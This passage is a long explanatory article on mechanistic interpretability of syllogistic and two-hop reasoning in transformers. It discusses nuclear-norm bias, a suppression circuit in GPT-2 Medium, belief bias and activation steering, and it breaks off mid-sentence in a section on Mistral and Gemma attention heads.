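Learning that Rex has lungs changes o_lungs, and learning that Lassie is a dog changes v_Lassie. The product of o_lungs and v_Lassie therefore changes too, although no training example pairs Lassie with lungs.

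With more than one number per token, x could take any value, but gradient descent still favours 1. The reason lies in two ways of measuring the size of a matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its main directions. For a two-by-two matrix, the square of the nuclear norm equals the sum of the squared entries plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, which here is x − 1:

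> Frobenius norm = √(3 + x²)
>
> nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|)

| x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, and the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1. At x = 1, the columns for Rex and Lassie are identical and W is a single outer product, like one stored rule in a hand-set network. Training W as a single matrix leads to a small Frobenius norm, and training it as two factors leads to a small nuclear norm.

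### The theorem

The example simplifies real training, which only makes right answers more probable than wrong ones and doesn't fix any entry at 1. Real training also involves many categories and the columns for the relations.

Once a network gets every training question right, it can still reduce its loss by making all its logits larger. The weights therefore keep growing, and what matters is the direction in which they grow. Huang and colleagues relate this direction to an optimisation problem:

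> minimise ½‖W‖²
>
> subject to logit(right answer) − logit(wrong answer) ≥ 1, for every trained question and every wrong answer

‖W‖ is the Frobenius norm in the version with one matrix and the nuclear norm in the version with two. The nuclear norm applies there because gradient descent on two factors tends toward a small value of ½(‖W_O‖² + ‖W_V‖²), using Frobenius norms, and the minimum of this expression over all factorisations of W is W's nuclear norm.

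Both problems have exact solutions. Let k be the number of members in each category whose property the network learns in training, and u the number whose property it has to infer. With two matrices, the right property beats every wrong answer by at least √(k/u) or 1, whichever is smaller. With one matrix, the right property and the other properties tie exactly. In the experiment, k was 1 and u was 3, so the guaranteed lead is √(1/3), or about 0.58. Because the weights keep growing, any lead in the solution eventually becomes near certainty, whereas a tie remains a tie. One known example per category is therefore enough. (The expression for the nuclear norm in the example above also occurs in the proof, as the case where k and u are both 1.)

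The proof does not fully cover the trained network. Huang and colleagues prove only that the direction satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum of the two-matrix problem over W_O and W_V. It is known to reach the true minimum when there are two possible answers, and they conjecture that it also does when there are more. The proof also assumes fixed attention weights. They extend the negative result for one matrix to trainable attention, from a symmetrical starting point, but leave the harder two-matrix case to future work. The experiment suggests that the conclusion still holds when attention is trained.

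### Accidental pairings

The optimisation problem does not depend on why A and B occur together. If the only two people from Iceland in the training data both program in Python, the constraints are the same as if all Icelanders had to program in Python. The theorem therefore predicts that a network will infer B from A as readily when the pairing is accidental as when it reflects a true rule.

To test this, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five open-weight language models from 2024 on facts about invented people. Each test had five pairs of a category and a property, with 20 people per pair. The training data gave the property for only four of the 20. One test used real associations between cities and languages, and another matched the same cities with the wrong languages. The other three used arbitrary pairs, such as a country of birth and a programming language.

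They then ranked ten candidate answers, the five categories and five properties, by probability. These are the average ranks of the expected property for the other 16 people in each group, where 0 means first place:

| Model | City, real language | City, wrong language | Country, programming language | Profession, colour | Sport, music |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
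| OLMo 7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

A model that recognised the type of answer but guessed among the five properties would have an average rank of 2. Seventeen of the 20 averages for false or arbitrary pairs are better than that, though some only slightly. The models clearly extend these pairs to new people, but less reliably than real ones. Pretraining had probably linked Paris with French, which would help with the real pairs and interfere with the false ones. The results also somewhat overstate performance, because for each model and test Huang and colleagues report results from the learning rate that gave the best rank on the test questions.

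The same tendency appeared with real people when ten birthplaces were randomly paired with ten sports. Average ranks ranged from 0.68 to 3.30, compared with 4.5 for guessing among the sports, although Llama 3's result varied greatly between runs.

### Is this a syllogism?

In some ways, the network with two matrices works as a syllogism requires. W_V turns a member into a hidden vector and W_O turns that vector into answers, like the membership and rule matrices in the hand-set network. If the training data include the property for at least half of the members of each category, the columns for Rex and Lassie are identical in the solution, so their shared vector acts as the category. The answer also depends on the membership premise. If the training data had listed Lassie as a fish, the network would have answered that she has gills.

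The rule is a guess, since one dog with lungs doesn't imply that all dogs have them. A network could still form a rule by guesswork and then apply it deductively, but what this network learns doesn't behave like a rule.

Suppose we add Fido, a dog without lungs, to the small matrix. The dog row becomes (1, 1, 1) and the lungs row (1, 0, x). Logically, Fido refutes "all dogs have lungs", so nothing follows about Lassie. But the nuclear norm is now smallest at x ≈ 0.31, which still leans towards lungs. If nine of ten known dogs have lungs, x is about 0.68. These values resemble degrees of association, while a universal rule either holds or doesn't. (Huang and colleagues' theorem covers only data without exceptions.)

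The mechanism also makes the invalid inference from a shared property to a shared category. Swapping the rows of the small matrix doesn't change its nuclear norm, so a network that learns "Rex is a dog", "Rex has lungs" and "Garfield has lungs" will fill in that Garfield is a dog. The theorem also remains true if the two relations change places. In Huang and colleagues' data, each property belongs to only one category, so this inference would always give a true answer. Distinguishing it from the syllogism would require data in which categories share a property, such as dogs and cats that both have lungs.

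The network is therefore generalising from co-occurrence. Its answers match the syllogism's conclusions when every category has its own property and there are no exceptions.

### Two stored facts and the order of layers

The training data could instead state the rule "dogs have lungs" directly, along with "Lassie is a dog". The conclusion that Lassie has lungs then follows from what the network has learned, without examples of other dogs.

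But the network can combine the two facts only if it stores the fact about Lassie in an earlier layer than the fact about dogs. If the fact about Lassie is in layer 5 and the fact about dogs is in layer 3, the network answers both single questions correctly. Given the prompt "Lassie has", however, layer 5 produces "dog" after layer 3 has already finished. To use the fact about dogs, the network would need another copy of it in layer 6 or later, and training on single facts does not reward making one.

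In an early detailed study of this problem, *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on two-step questions until the networks grokked, meaning that they began to generalise long after fitting their training data. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) reports that Wang and colleagues could read the answer to the first step from the middle layers of these networks. This suggests that the networks composed two lookups. But they failed on new combinations of facts that had occurred only in single-step questions.

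Johnston and colleagues examined this limit more closely. They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 randomly assigned relations, such as a mother, boss or best friend, and four other properties, such as a birth city. They trained small transformers on single questions ("What was Bob's mother?") and two-step questions ("What was Bob's mother's boss?"). Every fact appeared in a single question, but they left various parts out of the two-step questions.

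The networks could answer an unseen two-step question if both of its facts had occurred in the same positions in other two-step questions. If either fact had not, they did no better than guessing. For the syllogism, the network would therefore need training on the two premises and also on examples that use Lassie's membership as a first step ("Lassie has fur") and the rule about lungs as a second step ("Rex has lungs"). The network with one attention head also generalised from examples like "Rex has lungs", so success after such training could come from either mechanism.

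### Storing each fact twice

Johnston and colleagues tested the idea of a second copy by measuring how much information the networks had to store. A network could answer two-step questions in three obvious ways. It could store each fact once and use the same lookup twice, but the researchers believe this is impossible without some kind of loop. It could store each fact twice, once in earlier layers and once in later ones. Or it could memorise the answer to every two-step question separately.

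The three methods need very different amounts of memory. With 1,000 people, specifying one person takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. Counting only the 17 relations, the totals are:

| Method | Answers stored per person | Total bits | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one copy, used twice | 17 | 169,000 | 85,000 |
| two copies | 34 | 339,000 | 169,000 |
| every two-step answer | 289 | 2,880,000 | 1,440,000 |

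The figure of two bits per parameter comes from earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li on how many facts a transformer can memorise. Johnston and colleagues trained networks of different sizes and used the remaining errors to estimate how much each had learned. If each parameter stores two bits, the results fit two copies far better than either alternative.

When the networks wrote down the first answer before giving the second, the results were consistent with a single copy. A written "dog" goes back in at the first layer like any other word, so the network can reuse the same lookup. A network that repeats its layers, like Vompa and Tammet's, which repeated them eight times, could in principle do this without writing anything.

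The capacity evidence is suggestive but indirect. The experiments test the two-bit figure and the storage method together, and the same setup gave only about 1.6 bits per parameter on single questions. The curves also bent in ways that neither assumption predicts, and results were less consistent for networks with 12 layers than for those with four. Johnston and colleagues also trained probes (simple classifiers that read information from activations) to find the intermediate person, which Wang and colleagues' results suggest should be possible. The probes did no better on networks that seemed to compose facts than on those that seemed to memorise answers. The tests with missing facts are stronger evidence, because networks with a reusable lookup should have passed them.

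Even a network with room for two copies may not learn them. When Johnston and colleagues reduced the number of relations from 17 to four, some small networks memorised two-step answers one by one and barely learned the single facts. With only four relations, each two-step answer occurred more often than each single fact, so memorising it lowered the loss faster. Once these answers had filled the network, it could not learn the facts without forgetting some answers.

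### Recognising the category again

A syllogism needs only one copy of each premise. In Johnston and colleagues' data, any person can come first or second in a question, but in a syllogism Lassie is always a member and lungs are always a property. A model could therefore store memberships in early layers and rules in later ones. For the prompt "dogs have", the word "dog" can pass through the early layers in the residual stream and reach the rule unchanged.

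But the rule then has to respond both to the embedding of the word "dog" in the prompt and to the vector an earlier layer writes when it looks up Lassie's category. The network can answer all the single questions correctly even if these two vectors are completely different.

Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, show that this mismatch occurs. They trained a GPT-2 network on single facts linking C to A and A to B. They then took its activations at the end of a membership prompt, where it was about to output A, and inserted them in place of A in a rule prompt. The network failed completely to produce B, although it could produce B when given the word A itself.

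Lin and colleagues address this by adding training examples in which A is both the input and the correct output, such as "dog" followed by "dog". They call these examples an identity bridge. With one type of membership relation, networks trained on the bridge and the single facts correctly answered nearly all the two-step questions, though none had appeared in training. When some of the bridge examples were removed or corrupted, accuracy closely followed the share left intact.

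### How the bridge works

The bridge looks as if it should let the network carry out the two steps in order. Lin and colleagues found that it can work differently. They analysed a simpler network that adds up the embeddings of the words in the prompt and multiplies the sum by an output matrix. This again makes the logits depend on a product of two trained matrices, so training again favours a small nuclear norm. Reduced to one syllogism, with rows for inputs and columns for answers, the product is:

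| W | dog | lungs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lassie | 1 | x |
| dog | 1 | 1 |

The membership premise sets the top left entry, the rule sets the bottom right, and the bridge sets the bottom left. This is the same matrix as before with its entries reordered, so the nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1.

Without the bridge, the bottom left entry is also unknown. If we call it y, the nuclear norm is √(4 + (x − y)²) as long as xy is at most 1. Its minimum is 2, reached whenever x and y are equal and between −1 and 1. Setting both to zero therefore gives the same norm as setting both to one, so minimising the norm doesn't favour the conclusion.

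This is again a simplification. For the full problem, Lin and colleagues prove that the right answer has the highest logit for every two-step question, given the bridge and enough entities. Without the bridge, some wrong answer always has a higher logit. Both results assume one type of membership relation.

The value x = 1 is a direct link from Lassie to lungs. Training creates this link from the two premises, so in a sense the inference takes place during training. When the network is later asked about Lassie, it uses the link without looking up the rule about dogs. Changing the rule after training would therefore not change the answer about Lassie, as in the hand-set network that multiplied its two matrices in advance.

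The direct link also can't separate questions about different relations. Suppose the network has learned both Lassie's breed and her owner, and the question asks which country one of them comes from. The sum can link Lassie to Scotland and to the United States, but it can't match each country to the right question, because the entries for "breed" and "owner" are the same for every dog. When Lin and colleagues increased the number of such relations from one to nine, the simple network's accuracy fell steadily.

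GPT-2's accuracy fell in a similar way, as did the accuracy of three newer designs modelled on LLaMA, Qwen 3 and Gemma. Lin and colleagues take this as evidence that full transformers also rely on direct links. The similar decline is suggestive, and GPT-2's logits for single words also resembled the simple network's. But a network that composed its lookups imperfectly might also lose accuracy, because more relations mean more facts to store and align.

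Starting GPT-2 with smaller random weights, or penalizing large weights more strongly, restored much of the lost accuracy. As these networks trained, the activations after "Lassie is a" moved closer to those for "dog", and accuracy on two-step questions rose as they did. This would be expected if the networks were starting to compose the facts. But Lin and colleagues observed this alignment mainly in two-dimensional plots of the activations, which can distort distances, and they didn't intervene to check whether the answers depended on it.

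They also looked for direct links in pretrained language models by fine-tuning them on single facts and then leaving the first relation out of the question. For example, they asked in which city a novel "was born" instead of where its author was born. The probability of the author's birthplace rose most for questions that the model had learned to answer through fine-tuning. This fits a direct link from novel to city, but since a novel can't be born, the model might have taken the question to be about the author and gone from novel to author to city.

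## The syllogism circuit reported in GPT-2 Medium

Guo and colleagues trained their three-layer network only on two-step arguments, whereas Kim and colleagues looked for a circuit that had formed during ordinary language-model training. They chose GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers of 16 attention heads each, because performance on syllogisms rises sharply between the small and medium versions of GPT-2. The circuit they report suppresses A because A is repeated, which leaves B as the answer. It doesn't look up A from C and then B from A.

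### The completion task

The prompt is again "All C are A. All A are B. Therefore, all C are", and the model succeeds if B gets a higher logit than A:

> δ = logit(B) − logit(A) > 0

Kim and colleagues used 90 prompts, made by taking three letters at a time and assigning them to C, A and B in all six possible ways. Each prompt therefore has a counterpart with A and B swapped, so a model that simply favoured some letters over others would score exactly 50%. GPT-2 Medium scored 67%, so the letters' roles affect its answer, but not reliably.

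The measure takes into account only the tokens A and B, so a model can succeed even if its top prediction is something else. Completing the conclusion with A is also valid, since "all C are A" is the first premise. A positive δ therefore means that the model prefers the new consequence to the repeated one, not that it prefers a valid conclusion to an invalid one.

### How the circuit works

To find the circuit, Kim and colleagues corrupted the prompt in two ways. In one, they replaced the second A with an unused letter, which reveals the components that depend on the match between the premises.

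The other was to replace all the terms. Suppose the clean prompt uses K, M and T for C, A and B, and the corrupted prompt uses D, R and W. The measure still compares T with M, although neither letter is in the corrupted prompt. If patching in a clean activation raises δ, that activation either carries T or suppresses M. If patching lowers δ, the activation probably carries M.

The resulting account has four stages. (Heads have a layer number and a head number, both counted from zero, so 11.10 is head 10 in layer 11.)

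The prompt ends with "all C are", which repeats the start of the first premise. Heads 9.9, 11.1 and 12.1 attend from the last position to the first A and copy it, much as an induction head continues a repeated phrase. On their own, they would make the model answer A.

Meanwhile, heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15 and 7.2 detect that A occurs twice. They are induction heads that attend from the second A to the full stop after the first A.

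Head 11.10 then moves information from the second A to the position of B, where that information suppresses A. The head's average attention weight on the second A is 0.15, higher than on any other position.

Finally, heads 14.14, 15.14 and 18.12 copy information from B's position to the last position. Head 19.1 attends to the second A and to C, and suppresses A directly. From about layer 14 onwards, the information arriving at the last position favours B.

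A simple model shows how suppression can change the answer. Let a and b be the vectors for A and B, each of length one and at right angles to each other. The early heads add h·a to the last position. Head 11.10 changes the vector at B's position from b to b − k·a, and the later heads copy g times this vector to the last position. The logit of B is then g and the logit of A is h − gk, so

> δ = g(1 + k) − h

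If g = 1 and h = 1.2, δ is −0.2 without suppression (k = 0), and the model answers A. With k = 0.5, δ is 0.3 and the model answers B, even though no head in this account uses A to find B.

Path patching, which changes only what one component passes to another, gives better evidence that the repetition of A matters than patching head 11.10 does. Patching in the head's clean output would raise δ even if the head always suppressed the term just before B, whether or not that term had occurred earlier. The head would then suppress A in the clean prompt and the unused letter in the corrupted one. When Kim and colleagues used path patching to replace the four induction heads' contributions to head 11.10 with those from the corrupted prompt, δ fell. These induction heads respond to a match between the two mentions of A, which the corrupted prompt lacks.

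### What the negative diagonal shows

The most direct evidence from the weights concerns head 11.10's output-value matrix. Let eᵢ be the embedding of letter i and uⱼ the unembedding vector of letter j. If the head attends fully to letter i, its effect on the logit of letter j is

> uⱼᵀ W_O W_V eᵢ

Kim and colleagues computed this for all 26 × 26 pairs of letters. The diagonal, where i and j are the same letter, is clearly negative, so when the head attends to a letter such as M, it lowers that letter's logit. This result uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of prompts.

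However, it describes only part of what the head does. The calculation assumes that the attended position still holds the letter's original embedding, although eleven layers have already added to it, and it leaves out the normalisation between layers. It also converts the head's output straight into logits. In the circuit, head 11.10 writes at B's position, where the direct effect would be on the word that follows B in the premise. It can affect the conclusion only if a later head carries the suppression to the last position. One could check this by including a later head's matrices in the product:

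> uⱼᵀ (W_O W_V)₁₅.₁₄ (W_O W_V)₁₁.₁₀ eᵢ

If head 15.14 carries the suppression, this diagonal should be negative too. The output-value matrix doesn't show where head 11.10 attends. The head would suppress C in the same way if it attended to C, and only the query-key matrix could explain why it attends to the repeated A.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) analysed a similar head, 10.7 in GPT-2 Small, more completely in *Copy Suppression*. They tested the model's whole vocabulary, using the output of the first MLP layer in place of the original embeddings. For 84.7% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column. They also analysed the query-key matrix and found that for 95.7% of tokens, the head responds most strongly to an earlier mention of the token that the model is about to predict. When they removed everything the head does except this suppression, 76.9%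 of its effect on ordinary text remained. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of head 11.10, and the head's 26-letter diagonal doesn't cover words such as "people" or "blond".

### Removing the circuit and keeping only the circuit

The circuit that Kim and colleagues report consists of 15 of the model's 384 heads. When they replaced the outputs of these heads with averages, one head after another, δ fell. When they instead did this to all the other heads, δ returned to its original level. The circuit is therefore necessary and sufficient on these prompts, provided that all the MLP layers stay intact. The result also held when they replaced letters with numbers, or "All … are" with "Each … is".

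The paper's appendix gives a formula for the sufficiency test that would average only the circuit's heads. Adding them all back would then restore the whole model, so any circuit would pass. The text alongside the formula describes the correct test, and the experiment seems to have used it, because the circuit failed on some other prompts.

Five of the nine heads that carry information to the last position favour A. The circuit therefore contains both the model's tendency to repeat the first premise and the correction. Passing the sufficiency test means the circuit reproduces the whole model's average δ, which includes the cases the model gets wrong.

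### Real words and false premises

Kim and colleagues then used words instead of letters. The circuit was necessary whether the premises were true ("all men are humans") or false ("all people are blond"), but it was sufficient only when they were true. They suspected that beliefs encoded in other attention heads interfere with the circuit.

The ablation result suggests otherwise, because the circuit alone did worse than the whole model. If the other heads mainly worked against a conclusion like "all pilots are blond", removing them should have raised δ, so on balance they were helping. The test shows only that the circuit's 15 heads aren't enough for these prompts. Beliefs might still interfere, through some of the other heads or through the circuit itself.

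Kim and colleagues also found evidence of belief bias by changing C. If all A have B, the choice between A and B shouldn't depend on which C the argument is about. Changing C lowered δ by an average of 0.66 (±1.27) when the terms were words and by 0.00 (±0.64) when they were letters.

The zero for letters is weaker evidence than it looks, because the effects of swapping one arbitrary letter for another should cancel on average, even in a circuit that depends heavily on C. The spread of ±0.64 suggests that changing C favours B on some prompts and A on others. With words, the change isn't symmetrical, because a different subject can make a true premise false. The 0.66 suggests that the meanings of the words matter, but this experiment doesn't show which heads are responsible.

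### Equivalent premises, different answers

Of the 24 valid forms, 15 are valid even if some classes are empty, and Kim and colleagues tested all 15 with letters. The circuit was necessary for ten forms and sufficient for five. For four forms, it was both necessary and sufficient, and the average δ was positive. The model scored at least 60% on only these four: 67% on Barbara, 68% on two others, and 84% on AII-3. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuit supports syllogistic reasoning in general.

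Their accuracy figures also allow a stricter test. "Some C are A" is logically equivalent to "some A are C", and "no A are B" to "no B are A". Some of the 15 forms are therefore the same problem with the terms in a different order:

| Form | Prompt | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AII-1 | Some C are A. All A are B. Therefore, some C are | 43% |
| AII-3 | Some A are C. All A are B. Therefore, some C are | 84% |
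| EAE-1 | All C are A. No A are B. Therefore, no C are | 59% |
| EAE-2 | All C are A. No B are A. Therefore, no C are | 8% |
| EIO-1 | Some C are A. No A are B. Therefore, some C are not | 18% |
| EIO-2 | Some C are A. No B are A. Therefore, some C are not | 9% |
| EIO-3 | Some A are C. No A are B. Therefore, some C are not | 53% |
| EIO-4 | Some A are C. No B are A. Therefore, some C are not | 53% |

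The order of the terms makes a large difference to accuracy within each group, whereas a model that followed the logic would do equally well on all the prompts in a group. In the two AII forms, changing "C are A" to "A are C" nearly doubles the accuracy, and the four EIO forms show the same pattern. This fits the repetition stage of the circuit, because only "C are A" lets the model continue "C are" by copying A. In EAE-2, A follows "are" in both premises and B never does. The model preferred "no C are A" in 92% of these prompts, although the first premise is that all C are A.

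The figures also show that GPT-2 Medium does not always suppress repeated terms. In all 15 forms, C and A each occur twice in the prompt and B occurs once, so a model that always chose the unrepeated term would score 100% on every form. GPT-2 Medium scored only 4% on AEE-2 ("No C are A. All B are A. Therefore, no C are"). It seems to have competing tendencies, copying and suppression, and the wording affects which is stronger.

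### Pythia, Llama and Qwen

Kim and colleagues found similar suppression in the other sizes of GPT-2, although the smallest often failed the task and the contributions of individual heads were more complex in larger models. A version of GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on argumentative texts showed almost the same patterns as the original.

They also tested three other model families, with these accuracies in percent:

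| Model | Letters | True premises | False premises | Pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 70M | 19 | 2 | 2 | erratic |
| Pythia 160M | 0 | 12 | 21 | erratic |
| Pythia 410M | 99 | 40 | 51 | compatible |
| Pythia 1B | 30 | 31 | 43 | compatible |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100 | 81 | 70 | compatible |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 100 | 96 | 90 | variant |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 100 | 99 | 90 | variant |

"Compatible" means that information flows between positions and a head suppresses A, much as in GPT-2 Medium. In the Qwen models, the suppression happens at the last position instead of B's position.

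This is weaker evidence than the ablations in GPT-2 Medium, because Kim and colleagues chose each model's suppression head by hand, using its patching score and position, and compared patterns of activity. A compatible pattern doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Pythia 1B counts as compatible even though it preferred A to B in 70% of the letter prompts. Three of the four Pythia models also did better with false premises than with true ones, the opposite of what one would expect from belief bias.

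### The same heads without syllogisms

Many of the circuit's heads also contribute to tasks that involve no deduction. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) studied GPT-2 Medium on short, unfinished texts. In one example, Matthew and Robert enjoy themselves at school, and the text ends with "Robert gave a ring to". The correct next word is "Matthew". The model detects that "Robert" is repeated, suppresses it and copies the other name. The most important head for this task was 19.1, which suppresses A in the syllogism circuit. Here it attends to the second "Robert" and lowers that name's logit.

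In another of their tasks, the model has to name the colour of one of three objects. Heads 14.14 and 15.14, which carry B in the syllogism, copy the colour to the output. Merullo and colleagues also gave the model sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which it has to complete with a later year. The model uses heads 5.8, 6.1, 6.15, 7.2, 9.9 and 11.1 for this task. At least nine of the 15 heads in the syllogism circuit therefore have a role in these other tasks.

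Head 19.1 suppresses whatever it attends to, whether that is a name, a colour or a middle term. On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the answers right, but accuracy rose to 78.1% when Merullo and colleagues forced head 19.1 to attend to the two wrong colours. Forcing three more heads to do the same raised it to 93.7%.

A model can learn this suppression without seeing syllogisms. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues found that the suppression head they studied reduces the model's loss on ordinary text, so training favors such a head. *Copying Before Suppression*, from October 2026, followed one through the training of Pythia 160M.

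*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows the suppression head's attention to the second mention of a repeated token rising from 0.009 at training step 2,000 to 0.849 at step 3,000. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, Pythia 160M never ranked B above A when the terms were letters and seldom did when they were words. A strong suppression head therefore isn't enough for the syllogism, because the head also has to attend to the middle term.

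### Prompts that would separate suppression from the rule

On the Barbara template, suppressing the repeated term and outputting the other one gives the same answer as the rule, without representing "all" or checking validity. The 15 forms that Kim and colleagues tested are all valid, so they cannot show whether the model would also output invalid conclusions.

The corrupted prompt, "All C are A. All Q are B. Therefore, all C are", is invalid, and δ falls. But both hypotheses predict this fall, because B no longer follows under the rule, and under suppression A is no longer repeated and so isn't suppressed.

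On other prompts, the predictions differ:

| Prompt | Suppression favours | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All C are A. Some A are B. Therefore, all C are | B | A only |
| All C are A. All B are A. Therefore, all C are | B | A only |
| All A are C. All A are B. Therefore, all C are | B | neither A nor B |
| All C are A. All A are B. Therefore, all D are | B or C | nothing about D |
| All C are A. All A are B. All D are E. All E are F. Therefore, all C are | B or F | A and B, but not F |

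The first prompt is the most useful because it differs from Barbara only in changing "all" to "some", while the terms, their positions and the repetition of A stay the same. If δ and the contribution of head 11.10 barely change, the circuit isn't using the quantifier that makes the argument valid.

On the second prompt, GPT-2 Medium would probably rank A above B, as it did in EAE-2, where the terms are in the same order. A is the logically correct choice, but copying would explain the result just as well. δ isn't a suitable measure for the third and fourth prompts because neither A nor B follows. It would be better to compare B with an unrelated letter and check whether B's advantage disappears when the argument becomes invalid.

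The last prompt tests whether the model can connect the right premises. Suppression removes A and E but provides no way to choose between B and F. Llama 2 7B behaved like this when Guo and colleagues added an irrelevant pair of premises. This suggests that Llama 2 used suppression, but nobody has shown that it did.

Reversing the premises would be another useful check. "All A are B. All C are A. Therefore, all C are" is still valid, so a circuit for the rule should still produce B, even though B now comes before the second A. GPT-2 can only attend to earlier positions, so head 11.10 could no longer attend from B to the second A, and the suppression would have to happen some other way.

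Kim and colleagues describe the circuit as error correction and write that it doesn't involve general, abstract logical primitives. But they also call it a content-independent reasoning mechanism that transfers between forms. The results support the narrower claim that GPT-2 Medium has a general way of suppressing repeated words that often helps it complete valid syllogisms.

### Validity and plausibility in later models

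Later studies have tested invalid syllogisms, but in other models and usually by asking for a judgement instead of a completion. Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models, and most showed belief bias, meaning they did better when logic and common sense agreed.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside ten models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Their 1,280 syllogisms cover all 64 possible pairs of premises, and about 58% are invalid. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 32B in percent:

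| Syllogism | Immediate answer | Written reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| valid, true conclusion | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| valid, false conclusion | 60.9 | 93.1 |
| invalid, true conclusion | 67.5 | 86.6 |
| invalid, false conclusion | 98.0 | 100.0 |

When the model answered immediately, a mismatch between validity and truth lowered its accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. Writing out its reasoning removed most of this effect.

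To find how the model represents validity, Bertolazzi and colleagues averaged its activations over the arguments it judged valid and subtracted the average over those it judged invalid. They did the same for single statements the model judged true or false. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The validity vector's similarity to the vectors for two unrelated distinctions, such as harmless versus harmful, was much closer to zero.

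Adding or subtracting the truth vector in some of the later layers also reversed many of the model's judgements of validity, and the validity vector could likewise reverse judgements of truth. This is causal evidence that the two judgements share part of their representation. It doesn't show how the model works out validity, because the vectors come from the last position, just before the answer. Some of the overlap might reflect the similar meanings of the answer words "valid" and "true".

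Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), including all three researchers from the circuit study, tried to correct the bias directly in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*. They subtracted the average activation for wrong judgements from the average for correct ones, then added the difference, scaled by a factor α, to the model's activations as it ran. With the best α, Llama 3.2 1B's accuracy rose from 58.2% to 73.6%, and its measured content bias fell from 44.0 to 6.4.

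This kind of steering doesn't necessarily improve the model's logic. A negative α generally raised accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α raised it on invalid ones, so the vector may mainly have changed how readily the model answered "valid". No fixed α helped Llama 3.2 3B, so Valentino and colleagues chose the sign for each argument by checking whether most of the labelled training examples with the most similar activations were valid. Accuracy rose from 77.8% to 92.6%.

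The improvement suggests that the activations contain information about validity that the model wasn't using. But the training and test arguments came from the same set of forms, so the method may detect familiar forms rather than validity in general. The fixed steering vectors also showed limited transfer to other reasoning tasks. On ProntoQA, a test of deduction from several premises, accuracy rose by 4.0 points for Llama 3.2 1B and 2.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell by 10.0 for Gemma 2 9B.

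Neither study tests the circuit in GPT-2 Medium. Both change the whole residual stream and don't isolate a suppression head. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), an entry in a competition on judging validity independently of plausibility, cites the circuit's vulnerability to belief bias as a reason for using formal verification. When the system's five votes on an argument split three to two, it passes the decision to the theorem prover Z3. This applies Kim and colleagues' conclusion but adds no new evidence for it. Researchers could test the circuit by turning the invalid arguments in these datasets into completion prompts for GPT-2 Medium and repeating the same patching and ablation of head 11.10.

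## Rule-finding and fact-finding heads in Mistral and Gemma

A model can't use the suppression that Kim and colleagues found in GPT-2 Medium to choose between two chains of premises. In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) studied a task that requires this choice. They used Mistral 7B and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, all open-weight models from 2023 and 2024.

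### Two rules, three facts and a question

With the letters changed to match our syllogism, a typical problem is:

> Rules: K or M implies P. A implies B.
>
> Facts: K is true. M is false. A is true.
>
> Question: what is the truth value of B?

The model has to answer with a minimal proof: "A is true. A implies B; B True." If A were false, the proof would end with "B undetermined", because B could still be true for another reason. The prompt starts with six worked examples for Mistral and four for Gemma 2 9B. The letters and truth values are random.

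Hong and colleagues use "linear chain" for the rule "A implies B" together with the fact "A is true". This is the propositional form of our syllogism, with the membership premise reduced to that fact. As in SimpleLogic, there is no C to match and no general rule to instantiate, so the problem no longer distinguishes an individual (Lassie) from a class (the terriers). The model still has to connect the B in the question with the right rule, and that rule with A.

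Most of the analysis concerns the first letter of the answer, which the model must choose before writing any steps. For the linear chain this letter is A, a premise rather than the conclusion, so the search runs from B to the rule and then to A. In Guo and colleagues' three-layer network, it went from C through A to B. The first letter would be A even if A were false, since the proof would then start with "A is false". Only questions about P require the model to use the facts to choose the first letter, because the proof has to cite K, the true condition, instead of M.

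On 400 problems, Mistral was right about 96% of the linear questions and 70% of the "or" questions. Gemma 2 9B scored above 83% overall, and Gemma 2 27B was almost perfect. Mistral's 70% may be less impressive than it looks. When K and M have the same truth value, the proof can start with either. If true and false are equally likely, a model that found the right rule and then picked one of its conditions at random would choose an acceptable first letter 75% of the time. (Getting the whole proof right by luck would be harder.)

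### Four families of heads

To find the heads involved, Hong and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ only in the question letter, such as B and P. They ran the model on the original prompt, patched in one head's output from the altered prompt, and computed

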